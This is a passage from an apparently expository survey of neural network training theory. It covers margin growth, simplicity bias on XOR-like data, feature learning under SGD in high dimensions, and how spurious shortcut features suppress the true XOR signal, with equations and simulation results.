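The overall size of the weights doesn't affect which class the network predicts. Only their direction $\hat\theta = \theta/\|\theta\|$ matters, meaning their proportions to one another. To compare directions, Lyu and Li use the normalised margin, which for a two-layer network is

$$\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i y_i f(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^2}.$$

It measures how large the smallest correct-side output is for a given amount of squared weight. Lyu and Li prove that a smoothed version $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases after the loss has passed the threshold, and that the gap between the two versions closes over time. For two-layer networks, their central inequality is

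$$\frac{d \ln\tilde\gamma}{d\ln\|\theta\|} \;\ge\; 2\,\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\ln\|\theta\|}\right\|^2.$$

Every change of direction therefore raises the margin. The margin has an upper bound, so there must be later and later moments when the direction hardly changes while the weights grow.

At such a moment the gradient is nearly parallel to the weights. Each training example's term in the gradient is multiplied by $g_i \approx e^{-z_i}$, so an example with $z = 15$ counts 0.7% as much as one with $z = 10$. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest output matter. A weight direction with these two properties, suitably scaled, is a stationary point (a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT point) of the problem of minimising $\|\theta\|^2$ while keeping every $z_i$ at 1 or more. Lyu and Li prove that any direction the weights keep returning to is of this kind, and Ji and Telgarsky later proved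 that the weights settle on a single direction.

A stationary point always has the largest possible margin for a linear classifier, but not necessarily for a neural network. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent on a network ends with a smaller margin.

On the four XOR points, the best direction can be found by bounding the squared weight. A positive neuron adds $u_j|v_{j,1}|$ to the combined output at the two positive points, where $v_{j,1}$ is its first incoming weight. Its squared weight, $u_j^2 + \|v_j\|^2$, is at least $2u_j|v_{j,1}|$. Outputs of 1 at both positive points therefore require a squared weight of at least 4. The negative points require another 4, so the normalised margin cannot exceed 1/8 at any width. A network reaches 1/8 only if all its positive neurons point along $\pm e_1$ and all its negative neurons along $\pm e_2$, because weight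 in any other direction raises the smallest output less for the same squared weight.

Ordinary training can end far from the limit. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST at a constant learning rate, and after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) the normalised margin was about 0.00018 and still rising. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, with a loss below $10^{-800}$.

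### When a straight line is enough

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) followed a two-layer network of any width through all these phases. Phuong and Lampert had already done so for a more restricted kind of data, in which any single example, used as the weights of a linear classifier, separates the classes perfectly. Lyu and colleagues use linearly separable data that are also symmetric, meaning that for every example $x$ the dataset contains $-x$ with the opposite label. Their neurons use the leaky ReLU $\phi(z) = \max(z, \alpha z)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies negative inputs by $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero.

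On such data, every network with the largest possible margin computes a linear function, because pairing each neuron with a mirror image that has the opposite weights does not lower the normalised margin. The two responses combine to $\phi(z) - \phi(-z) = (1+\alpha)z$, which is linear. Lyu and colleagues prove that gradient flow from small enough weights converges to this linear classifier, even though the network could represent a more complicated boundary, as long as the layer starts with neurons of both signs. The probability of this is $1 - 2^{-(m-1)}$ for $m$ neurons, or 99.9% for 11.

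The neurons may still turn a long way after the early phase. Suppose the positive points are at (1, 0) and (1, 3), and the other class consists of their negatives. All the neurons first align with the average direction, (1, 1.5), or its opposite. But the linear classifier with the largest margin uses (1, 0), so later training has to rotate the neurons by 56 degrees. On XOR-like data, symmetry makes the early and final directions the same.

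If the initial weights are small enough, the wide network stays close to a copy of a two-neuron network up to any fixed time. But a small error could keep growing after that, so the proof needs another argument to reach infinite time. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the weights are already large and their direction is close enough to a local maximum of the margin, the direction stays nearby and converges to a direction with the same margin as that maximum. This theorem doesn't require linearly separable data, and Tsoy and Konstantinov use it for XOR.

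Lyu and colleagues also show that the link with the margin is fragile. They can add three positive examples to any linearly separable dataset so that the network stops short of the best margin. One example lies far out on the positive side. The other two lie barely on the positive side of the boundary, far apart in opposite directions along it. Gradient flow then converges to a classifier with a straight boundary, although a network with a bent boundary would have a larger margin. The early alignment determines this outcome, and later training does not correct it.

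### The result for XOR-like data

Tsoy and Konstantinov still assume the tight clusters and the symmetries under reflection and swapping that they needed for the early phase. In the plane, the eight points $(\pm0.9, \pm0.1)$ and $(\pm0.1, \pm0.9)$ have the required symmetry. They also assume that no example is nearly perpendicular to the four directions.

As the previous section described, a wide network that has captured all four directions behaves like a four-neuron network when its weights reach a small constant size. Assumption 5.4 is that, as the four-neuron network trains further, the direction of its weights converges to $\theta^{mm}$, in which all four neurons have the same size and point exactly along $e_1$, $-e_1$, $e_2$ and $-e_2$.

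Lemma 5.5 carries this over to the wide network. If the assumption holds and the initial scale $\sigma$ is below some threshold, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left\|\frac{\theta(t)}{\|\theta(t)\|} - \frac{\chi(\theta^{mm})}{\|\chi(\theta^{mm})\|}\right\| = 0.$$

Here $\chi$ copies the four-neuron network into the wide one. It divides each of the four neurons among the prominent neurons that share its direction, so that their combined output is unchanged, and gives every other neuron a weight of zero. The lemma therefore implies that the whole wide layer ends up as four groups of neurons whose combined function is a multiple of $|x_1| - |x_2|$, up to the slight smoothing of the activation.

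The result is conditional, since Tsoy and Konstantinov do not prove Assumption 5.4. They do prove two statements that make it plausible.

Proposition 5.7 guarantees that the four-neuron network fits the data if the starting sizes differ by at most a factor of 1,000, the largest is between 0.001 and 0.5, and the cluster radius and smoothing radius together are at most 0.01. At some time, $y_i f(x_i)$ exceeds 4.67 for every example, which puts the average loss below 0.0094. The convergence theorem, as Lyu and colleagues state it, requires an average loss below $\ln 2/n$, so this bound is enough on its own for datasets of up to 74 examples. Larger datasets require a further argument that the loss keeps falling.

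Proposition 5.8 states that $\theta^{mm}$ is a strict local maximum of the margin for the four-neuron network, and that the same holds for its copy in the wide network. The wide network's maximum is strict except for shifts of weight between neurons in the same group, because these shifts don't change the output or the total squared weight. They also leave the four directions unchanged.

Neither proposition rules out that the four-neuron network converges to another stationary point. A local maximum attracts the weights only if they come close enough to it, and the evidence that they do comes from simulation.

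### The simulations

For the four exact points, one can verify by hand that Assumption 5.4 holds. Each aligned neuron responds to only one of the points, so the four neurons grow independently and follow the same curve from different starting sizes. A neuron that starts at $10^{-7}$ is $8\ln 1000 \approx 55$ units of time behind one that starts at $10^{-4}$. When the lagging neuron's output reaches 1, the leading neuron's output is already about 4.5. By the time the lagging neuron's output reaches 10, growth has nearly stopped, and the leading neuron's output is only about 10.01. Long training thus makes the four neurons nearly equal. In real clusters, each neuron also responds to some examples from neighbouring clusters, so they no longer grow independently.

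Tsoy and Konstantinov tested that case with a four-neuron ReLU network on random clusters of radius at most 0.01 in the plane. They started the neurons in the four cluster directions with sizes $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$, $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. The sizes became almost identical, and the weights began to converge to $\theta^{mm}$. The gradients became so small that they had to raise the learning rate exponentially, eventually doubling it about every 512 steps. The run supports the assumption for very tight clusters and aligned starting directions, but it doesn't rule out a different limit for wider clusters.

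The two 4,096-neuron runs from the previous section are a direct test of a wide network's end state, and their alignment was still there after 8,192 epochs at a learning rate of 1/16. By then, the scale of the first layer had grown from 0.3 to about 5.5 with the lines through the two classes at 90 degrees, and to about 5.9 with the lines at 60 degrees.

The formula for the four exact points gives nearly the same growth. If "scale" means the overall length of the first-layer weights, it grows from 0.3 to about 5.4 over the same training time. The outputs at the training points are then between 7 and 8. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe the network as essentially converged at this stage, which is true of its directions. But doubling the outputs again at the same learning rate would take about 7.5 million more epochs, so no simulation of this kind gets close to the infinite-time limit.

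### What "intensifies" means

The lemma shows that, as training continues, the share of the total squared weight held by neurons outside the four groups shrinks to zero in the limit. Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise this as simplicity bias that intensifies later in training, and they write that the network forgets all the other features. However, the neurons outside the four groups need not shrink in absolute terms, and a linear probe could still use them by giving them large coefficients.

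The lemma gives no rate for the loss of share, which is probably slow. Suppose a neuron's direction makes it grow half as fast as the aligned neurons. While the aligned neurons grow from $10^{-4}$ to 1, the slower neuron's relative size falls by a factor of 100. While the outputs then rise from 1 to 20, the aligned neurons grow only from 1 to about 4.5, and the slower neuron's relative size falls by a further factor of about 2. This second stage takes more than 50 million units of time. Under gradient flow, then, most of the concentration happens before the network fits its data with confidence. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint saved soon after the fit differs greatly from one saved much later. The large simulation doesn't show whether they differ greatly either, because Tsoy and Konstantinov report the neurons' directions at the end of training but not how their shares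 changed during it.

The four surviving directions are the correct features for XOR, so the directions the network loses are leftovers from its random initialization. These might have helped with a later task, which is why Tsoy and Konstantinov also test earlier checkpoints on changed images. But the theorem does not cover networks that choose a misleading cue over the true rule, because the data contain no such cue.

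### Different end states on XOR

In this theory, every run that captures all four directions ends with the same function. That result depends on the set-up, as Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) found in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, using networks with only two hidden neurons. The output and each hidden neuron had a bias, which lets a hidden neuron switch on at a threshold other than zero. With biases, two hidden neurons are enough for XOR. When the corners of the square are projected onto one diagonal, two corners of the same class land in the middle and the other two land at the ends, so a V-shaped function separates the classes.

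Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 such networks on the four corners with the Adam optimiser, for ten million steps each. In 296 of them the loss fell below $10^{-12}$. These fell into six clusters of 88, 83, 34, 34, 32 and 25 networks, each with its own closed formula. The two most common were, up to scale,

$$\frac{1 - |x_1 + x_2|}{\sqrt2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|x_2 - x_1| - 1}{\sqrt2}.$$

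Both are right at all four corners, but they give opposite answers at the centre of the square. The first depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the second only on their difference. In the other four types, both neurons point in the same direction and switch on at different thresholds.

All six types use very few directions, consistent with simplicity bias. But the directions a network ends up with depend on its random start, and so do its outputs away from the training points. Maximizing the margin doesn't fully explain which type a network reaches. To produce the same outputs at the corners, the two formulas above need a squared weight of 4, leaving out the output bias, while the other four types need about 7.5. Yet 125 of the 296 networks ended in one of those four types.

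The comparison with Tsoy and Konstantinov is loose, because these networks differ from theirs in width, biases, optimiser and starting scale. Lyu and Li's theorem doesn't apply, because these networks have an output bias. Theiss and colleagues add that other training procedures might find further solutions.

Their main theorems help to explain what happens to unused features in networks with one hidden layer of any width. For ReLU and similar activations, they split the hidden layer's features into essential ones, which produce the bends in the function, and auxiliary ones, whose bends cancel or never reach the output. Auxiliary features can be arbitrarily strong without changing the function. But among all weights that compute the same function, those with the smallest sum of squares contain no auxiliary features, provided the essential features can reproduce the whole function, including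 any purely linear part, with the neurons available. Some functions fail this condition at every width, but $|x_1| - |x_2|$ meets it with four neurons. A larger normalised margin means a smaller sum of squared weights for the same smallest output, so where the condition holds, training that keeps raising the margin tends to remove unused features. They may remain if training stops early or gets stuck at a worse stationary point.

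### Networks that never fit the data

The results on growth and margins apply only after the network has classified every training example correctly. In a regression problem, where the network must match numbers instead of labels, small initial weights can prevent it from ever fitting the data, as with the three points in a V shape from the previous section. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) show in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that this can also happen with large samples, where it can be useful.

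Their targets are a linear function of the input plus random noise, and the network minimises the squared error. A wide network could fit every noisy target exactly. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, from small weights and with enough examples, it instead converges to

$$h(x) = \max(\beta_+\cdot x, 0) - \max(-\beta_-\cdot x, 0).$$

The vectors $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are the ordinary least-squares fits to the data on each side of the true function's zero line. They are nearly equal, so $h$ is nearly linear. Early in training, every neuron aligns with one of two opposite directions. The neurons in each group then switch on and off together for the rest of training. Without neurons in other directions, the network can't fit the noise. More neurons don't help, because they align with the same two directions.

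The proof requires on the order of $d^3\log d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and inputs that are not close to the zero line. In experiments without the second condition, the networks' behavior changed at about 3,000 examples in 5 dimensions and about 25,000 in 10. With fewer examples, the networks fitted the noise exactly and had a much higher test error. With more, they ended training close to the least-squares solution, with a test error close to the noise level.

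A few neurons in these experiments did not align early on. They grew later in training and fitted a handful of individual examples, which slightly lowered the training error and slightly raised the test error. The opposite happens in the XOR theorem, where neurons outside the main directions lose weight relative to the rest. This is because the four main directions already fit every example in XOR-like data, while in the regression problem the main directions leave errors that the stray neurons can fit.

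## XOR among many irrelevant inputs, with and without a misleading shortcut

The proofs for XOR-like data so far assume tight clusters, so that a neuron pointing at a cluster responds to every point in it. The task is harder when the label depends on two coordinates and all the others are random noise. The network has to find the two relevant coordinates first, and a simpler cue in a third coordinate can prevent this.

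### Finding two coordinates among many

Suppose each input consists of $d$ independent coin flips, +1 or −1, and the label is $y = -x_1x_2$. The relevant part of the input has length $\sqrt2$ and the noise has length $\sqrt{d-2}$, so for $d = 100$ the noise is seven times as long. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett's earlier work on random feature amplification (2022) also studied XOR clusters, but the separation between those clusters grows without limit, while here it stays fixed as the noise grows with $d$.

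Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary SGD can learn XOR among many irrelevant inputs. Both layers of a ReLU network are trained together, with a fresh batch of examples at every step. If the number of examples is about $d$ times some power of $\log d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, the loss tends to zero as $d$ grows.

Training is most difficult at the start, because a random neuron of length $\theta$ has a component of only about $\theta/\sqrt d$ along any given direction. For XOR, a neuron needs a component $w_{\text{sig}}$ in the first two coordinates, along $(1,-1)$ if its outgoing weight is positive and along $(1,1)$ if that weight is negative.

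Consider a positive neuron that leans slightly toward $(1,-1)$. The corners $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ both have label +1, so they pull the neuron in opposite directions. For most noise patterns, the noise alone determines whether the neuron is active. It is then active at both corners or at neither, and the two pulls cancel. Only when the noise nearly cancels out in the neuron's input does the slight lean decide, and the neuron is then active only at the corner it already leans toward. Averaged over the noise $\xi$, this gives

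$$\frac{d\|w_{\text{sig}}\|}{d\tau} = \frac{\sqrt2}{4}\,|a|\;P\big(|w\cdot\xi| \le \sqrt2\,\|w_{\text{sig}}\|\big) \approx \frac{\|w_{\text{sig}}\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\|w_{\text{sig}}\|.$$

Here $a$ is the outgoing weight and $\tau$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The approximation treats $w\cdot\xi$ as normally distributed and holds while $|a|$ and the length of the noise weights are both close to $\theta$. Glasgow's loss is twice the logistic loss defined earlier, so training runs twice as fast. At the start, the lean decides the outcome for about 11% of noise patterns when $d = 100$ and about 1% when $d = 10{,}000$. The component in the opposing direction, which would make the neuron respond to the wrong class, shrinks at the same rate of 0.4.

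The signal is therefore tiny at first but grows exponentially. It needs to grow by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ to match the noise weights. The time this takes grows only with the logarithm of $d$, from 5.8 units for $d = 100$ to 11.5 for $d = 10{,}000$. The batch size has to grow with $d$ itself, because the average push along the signal is only about $0.4\,\theta/\sqrt d$, while the sampling error of a batch of $m$ examples is of order $\theta/\sqrt m$. A batch therefore needs at least a few times $d$ examples to show the right direction reliably. Multiplying the batch size by the number of steps gives the total number of examples, which is $d$ times a power of $\log d$.

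Glasgow calls this the signal-finding phase. During this phase, the neurons evolve almost independently, as they do in the proofs of early alignment without noise. In the signal-heavy phase that follows, the incoming and outgoing weights of the neurons that have found the signal grow together, and growth in each layer speeds up growth in the other. These neurons outgrow the rest, so only a small fraction of the layer needs to find the signal. The loss also balances the four corners, because a corner that the network fits poorly has more weight in the gradient, so its neurons catch up.

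Training both layers matters for this argument. If the outgoing weights were fixed at equal size, the irrelevant components could grow about as fast as the signal, unless the four corners stayed closely balanced.

A lazy network, whose features barely change from their random initial values, needs on the order of $d^2$ examples for the same task. For $d = 1{,}000$, that is a million examples instead of a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No training method that treats all input directions alike can succeed with many fewer than $d$ examples, so Glasgow's result is close to the best possible for ordinary SGD.

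### XOR with no gap between the classes

Coin-flip inputs still leave a gap between the classes, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never near zero. In *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) replace the coin flips with Gaussian numbers and use the label $-\mathrm{sgn}(x_1x_2)$. About 15% of examples then have $x_1$ or $x_2$ within 0.1 of zero, which puts them very close to the boundary.

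The same four directions emerge. The signal again grows exponentially at first, but at a rate of about 0.25 instead of 0.4, because examples near the boundary contribute little. Later the neurons grow at different rates and are hard to follow individually, so Braun and Imaizumi track four blocks of neurons, one per direction. They prove that the blocks' total strengths stay nearly equal during the early phase.

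Their network also needs about $d$ examples times a power of $\log d$, but the guarantee on the loss is much weaker. The bound is a constant times $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$, a factor that is 0.62 for a million dimensions and still 0.43 for $10^{100}$. The guarantee on classification is more useful. If an example lies more than a fixed distance from the boundary, however small that distance is, the probability that the trained network classifies it correctly tends to 1 as $d$ grows. In their simulations, the only errors were extremely close to the boundary. The four-direction solution therefore does not depend on tight or even separated clusters.

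### Adding a shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar change only the third coordinate of Glasgow's data, $x_3$, which now equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$ and its opposite with probability $\lambda$. The minority group thus makes up a share $\lambda$ of the data, and a smaller $\lambda$ means a more reliable shortcut. At $\lambda = ½$, $x_3$ is noise again and the data are the same as Glasgow's. The other $d-3$ coordinates remain coin flips.

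They split each neuron's incoming weights into four perpendicular parts:

$$w = w_{\text{sig}} + w_{\text{opp}} + w_{\text{sp}} + w_\perp.$$

The signal part $w_{\text{sig}}$ is the component defined above, and the opposing part $w_{\text{opp}}$ is the component along the other diagonal of the first two coordinates. The spurious part $w_{\text{sp}}$ is the weight on $x_3$, and the orthogonal part $w_\perp$ contains the weights on the noise coordinates. Every neuron starts with an incoming weight vector of length $\theta$ in a random direction and an outgoing weight of $+\theta$ or $-\theta$.

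The shortcut has an advantage from the very first step. Whichever way a neuron points, $x_3$ agrees with the label in a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples on which the neuron is active, and the neuron is active on half of all examples. While the outputs are tiny, the weight on the shortcut therefore changes at the speed

$$\frac{dw_{\text{sp}}}{d\tau} = a\,\big(\tfrac12 - \lambda\big).$$

The size of $w_{\text{sp}}$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the shortcut can grow from zero, while the signal grows in proportion to the small component it already has. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the shortcut's speed is $0.4\,\theta$ and the signal's is about $0.4\,\theta/\sqrt d$. The shortcut therefore initially grows about $\sqrt d$ times as fast as the signal, which is ten times as fast in 100 dimensions and a hundred times as fast in 10,000.

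A linear cue is simpler than XOR in a precise sense. The cue is a single input coordinate that correlates with the label, so every neuron can learn it. For XOR, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each uncorrelated with the label, and a neuron gets a useful gradient from them only if it already combines them in roughly the right way.

### From head start to suppression

The proof divides training into three phases. Phase Ia is very short. Half of the neurons start with a shortcut weight opposite in sign to their outgoing weight, and the shortcut weight has to pass through zero. Such a weight typically has size $\theta/\sqrt d$, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ and $d = 100$ it reaches zero after about 0.25 units of time, or five steps at a learning rate of 0.05. By the end of the phase, all positive neurons respond more strongly to $x_3 = 1$ and all negative neurons to $x_3 = -1$.

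In Phase Ib, the two layers reinforce each other and the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. The phase lasts for a time of order $\log\log d$, and by its end $w_{\text{sp}}$ is much larger than all other parts of the neuron combined. The network's output is still small, but its sign already equals $x_3$ for almost every input. The signal weights have grown by at most a power of $\log d$ and are still close to their starting size.

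LaBonte and Muthukumar describe the signal in this phase as slow but not yet suppressed. Their formula for the gradient indicates that suppression begins even here. With a shortcut, the probability in the signal's growth rate becomes

$$P\big(|w\cdot\xi + w_{\text{sp}}| \le \sqrt2\,\|w_{\text{sig}}\|\big),$$

where $w_{\text{sp}}$ now stands for the weight itself. The noise has to nearly cancel the shortcut before the slight lean toward a corner makes any difference. Once $w_{\text{sp}}$ is three times as large as $\|w_\perp\|$, this happens about 1% as often as it would without the shortcut. The neuron is then active whenever $x_3$ has the right sign, and the pulls from opposite corners cancel again.

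One can estimate how much the signal grows before this happens. For a neuron with no initial weight on the shortcut, the equations for tiny outputs give $a = \theta\cosh(k\tau)$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = \theta\sinh(k\tau)$, with $k = ½ - \lambda$, in the positive case. If the noise is approximately normal, the signal's total growth, on a logarithmic scale, is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\cosh(k\tau)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-\frac12\sinh^2(k\tau)}\, d\tau = \frac{1}{1-2\lambda}.$$

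The signal therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 when $\lambda$ is close to zero, 3.5 at $\lambda = 0.1$, 7.4 at $\lambda = 0.25$ and 148 at $\lambda = 0.4$. In 100 dimensions it has to grow about tenfold to match the noise weights. By this rough estimate, a typical neuron's signal grows far too little at $\lambda = 0.1$ but more than enough at $\lambda = 0.4$. At values in between, neurons that start with a larger signal component have a better chance of matching the noise weights. The estimate does not cover later training, when the outputs are no longer small.

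That later part is Phase II, which takes up most of the run. The outputs are now determined by the shortcut, and the quantity $z = yf(x)$ is close to $+\bar\gamma$ on majority examples and $-\bar\gamma$ on minority examples, where $\bar\gamma$ is half the average of $w_{\text{sp}}^2$ over the neurons. The weight on the shortcut now grows at the relative rate

$$1 - \lambda - \psi(\bar\gamma), \qquad \psi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

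At $\lambda = 0.01$, this rate falls from 0.49 when $\bar\gamma$ is near zero to 0.04 at $\bar\gamma = 3$. The shortcut's growth slows because the network already classifies the majority examples correctly by a wide margin, so their weight in the gradient falls like $e^{-\bar\gamma}$.

The same fall in weight slows the signal's growth, and under an extreme correlation there are too few minority examples to make up for it. LaBonte and Muthukumar bound this growth by two terms, one that shrinks with the majority's weight and one that shrinks with the probability above. Both terms become exponentially small as $w_{\text{sp}}^2$ grows.

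### What the theorem establishes

Theorem 3.2 assumes that $\lambda$ is far below $1/\log d$, so the minority's share has to tend to zero as the dimension grows. It also requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, a layer width between a power of $\log d$ and a power of $d$, and a batch size well above $d$. With high probability, the network at the end of the run then satisfies

$$\text{majority accuracy} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \le d^{-C}$$

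for a large constant $C$. Majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0.

The network has many counterexamples to learn from, but learning from them is difficult because their total weight in the gradient remains small compared with that of the majority. If $\lambda = 1/\log^2 d$, for instance, the batches have to be so large that each still contains more than $d\log^4 d$ minority examples.

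The limit on $\lambda$ comes from Phase II, while Phase I works for any fixed $\lambda$ below ½. At the end of the run, $\bar\gamma$ is of order $\log\log d$ and the majority examples have lost most of their influence on the gradient. If the minority share were larger than this remaining influence, the minority examples would start to decrease the weight on the shortcut, which the proof requires to keep growing.

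LaBonte and Muthukumar describe the result as showing that the shortcut dominates even with as many examples as XOR alone would need. The match with Glasgow's theorem is close but not exact. If the initial weights are one over a power of $\log d$, as in Glasgow's theorem, the run is shorter than Glasgow's by a factor of $\log\log d$. If they are one over a power of $d$, the two runs are of the same order, but such small weights would also delay XOR without a shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem therefore doesn't compare two runs that are identical except for the shortcut. The bounds on signal growth are stronger evidence that the shortcut itself is responsible.

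### Simulations with a larger minority

The theorem does not cover fixed values of $\lambda$, so LaBonte and Muthukumar studied them by simulation. They used 100 input dimensions, ten hidden neurons, batches of 5,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.05 and $\theta = 0.01$.

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the run went through the phases described above. The weights on the shortcut first aligned with the outgoing weights, then grew exponentially, and finally increased only slowly. The signal remained suppressed throughout the plotted run. The same phases appeared with 1,000 dimensions and 100 neurons.

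With a large enough minority, the signal overtook the shortcut. The weight on the shortcut rose and then fell, and the network learned XOR late. The layer split into two groups of neurons, one carrying the signal and the other the shortcut, and the shortcut never disappeared. The signal group was larger for larger $\lambda$.

Such a split differs from the end state in Tsoy and Konstantinov's theorem, where every neuron outside the four XOR directions eventually loses its share of the weights. Here, a group of neurons outside those directions keeps reducing the loss on most of the examples.

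### A one-neuron model of the crossing

To estimate when XOR overtakes the shortcut, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduce the network to a single idealised neuron with two quantities, $s = \|w_{\text{sig}}\|$ and $r = \|w_{\text{sp}}\|$. The outgoing weight has the same size as the weight on the shortcut, $|a| = r$. The margins are $r(s+r)$ on the majority and $r(s-r)$ on the minority, so the neuron classifies minority examples correctly once $s$ exceeds $r$. The two quantities follow

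$$\frac{ds}{d\tau} = r^2\,\Gamma_{\text{sig}}\,s, \qquad \frac{dr}{d\tau} = r\,\Gamma_{\text{sp}},$$

where $\Gamma_{\text{sig}}$ is the sum of the two groups' weights in the gradient and $\Gamma_{\text{sp}}$ is the majority's weight minus the minority's.

Without a signal, the shortcut grows until the two groups balance, which Lemma 5.1 shows happens at $r^2 = \gamma^\star = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, this output corresponds to 90% confidence, which is how often the shortcut is right. The earlier result that weights grow forever does not apply because the network still gets the minority examples wrong.

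At this balance, the majority and the minority each contribute $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ to $\Gamma_{\text{sig}}$. The signal therefore grows exponentially at the rate $R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^\star$, as long as it is small enough not to change the margins. From a starting size $s_0$, it reaches the size of the shortcut at time

$$\tau^\star = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma^\star}/s_0)}{R}.$$

A natural starting value is $s_0 = 0.001$, the typical signal component $\theta/\sqrt d$ in the simulations with $d = 100$ and $\theta = 0.01$.

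| Minority share $\lambda$ | Settled weight on the shortcut | Growth rate of the signal | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.14 | 0.09 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.41 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 33 |

These times are measured from when the shortcut has settled. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the shortcut takes roughly 13 units of time to settle from weights of 0.01, so the crossing should come about 31 units after training starts, or about 620 steps at a learning rate of 0.05.

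The model predicts a crossing for every $\lambda$ above zero, because the shortcut stops growing and the signal does not. The simulation at $\lambda = 0.1$ showed no crossing over the plotted run. A longer run might have shown one, but the model is also biased toward predicting a crossing, because it treats the upper bound that LaBonte and Muthukumar proved on the signal's growth in Phase II as the actual rate. In a real network, a neuron dominated by the shortcut is active at opposite XOR corners alike, so its signal weight hardly grows. XOR then has to develop in neurons that the shortcut does not dominate, and a layer of ten may have none left.

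The last row of the table shows another weakness of the model, because a less reliable shortcut oddly delays XOR, from 17 to 33 units of time. This happens because the model ties the outgoing weight to the shortcut, so both vanish as $\lambda$ approaches ½ and the signal stops growing. But Glasgow proved that a network learns XOR without a shortcut, because the outgoing weights then grow together with the signal. The model is most informative for small $\lambda$, although even there it is probably too optimistic. In that range the crossing time grows as the minority shrinks, but more slowly than $1/\lambda$, because a more reliable shortcut also settles at a larger weight, which speeds up the signal in this model. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a version with many neurons to future work.

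### Parities and staircases

Before LaBonte and Muthukumar proved their theorem, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) ran experiments with a wider range of features in *Complexity Matters*. Their inputs are also lists of +1s and −1s. One block of coordinates determines the true label, a separate block determines the shortcut, and the rest are noise. This lets them vary how complex each feature is and how often the two agree. Their $\lambda$ is the majority's share, so their $\lambda = 0.9$ corresponds to $\lambda = 0.1$ here.

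The experiments used two families of features. A parity is a product of coordinates, and its degree is the number of coordinates in the product, so XOR is a parity of degree 2 up to sign. A staircase function is the sign of $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$, which a network can learn one term at a time, with each term making the next easier to learn. In the main experiments, the shortcut and the true feature were either parities of degrees 4 and 10, respectively, or staircases of degrees 7 and 14. The network had 100 hidden neurons and trained on fresh examples throughout.

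Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs until the network's predictions reached a correlation of 0.95 with the true feature on balanced data, or 97.5% accuracy. Simpler shortcuts delayed this point more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the true feature caused some delay. The strength of the shortcut's correlation with the label had little effect until it passed a threshold, after which the delay rose sharply. Even at $\lambda = 0.01$, the network eventually learned the true feature perfectly. This suggests that the failure described in Theorem 3.2 need not be permanent, since the theorem covers only a limited number of steps and a minority that shrinks with the dimension.

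They also explain part of the delay with a calculation. Suppose one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible and the rest still outputs almost zero. The gradient that builds the true feature in the rest is then $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be without the shortcut. This factor is 0.75 at $\lambda = 0.25$, 0.36 at 0.1 and 0.04 at 0.01. The same factor appears in the one-neuron model, where $\Gamma_{\text{sig}}$ falls from ½ to $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$.

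When the shortcut and the target are both parities, the shortcut's initial advantage grows by a factor of about $\sqrt n$ for each degree of difference between them, where $n$ is the total number of coordinates. Degrees 4 and 10 give an advantage of about $n^3$. A difference of one degree would give about $\sqrt n$, the same order as a linear shortcut's initial advantage over XOR.

In both tasks, the neurons also formed two separate groups. Almost all neurons that had picked up the shortcut kept it, while others gradually developed large weights on the true feature's coordinates. Assuming the network has already split cleanly into two parts, Qiu and colleagues prove that once a neuron's weight on each shortcut coordinate exceeds the sum of its weights on the true feature's coordinates, its true-feature weights receive no gradient. They add that a small network may therefore never learn the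 true feature, which is consistent with the suppressed run with ten neurons at $\lambda = 0.1$.

The network usually kept the shortcut after it had learned the true feature, even with regularisation. But when the correlation was weak, with a minority share of around 0.4, the shortcut faded from the hidden layer as training went on.

A simple formula accounts for the persistence. Let the true feature contribute $\gamma_c$ to the margin on every example, and let the shortcut add $\gamma_s$ on the majority and subtract it on the minority. The average loss, up to a constant factor, is

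$$(1-\lambda)\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\big) + \lambda\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\big).$$

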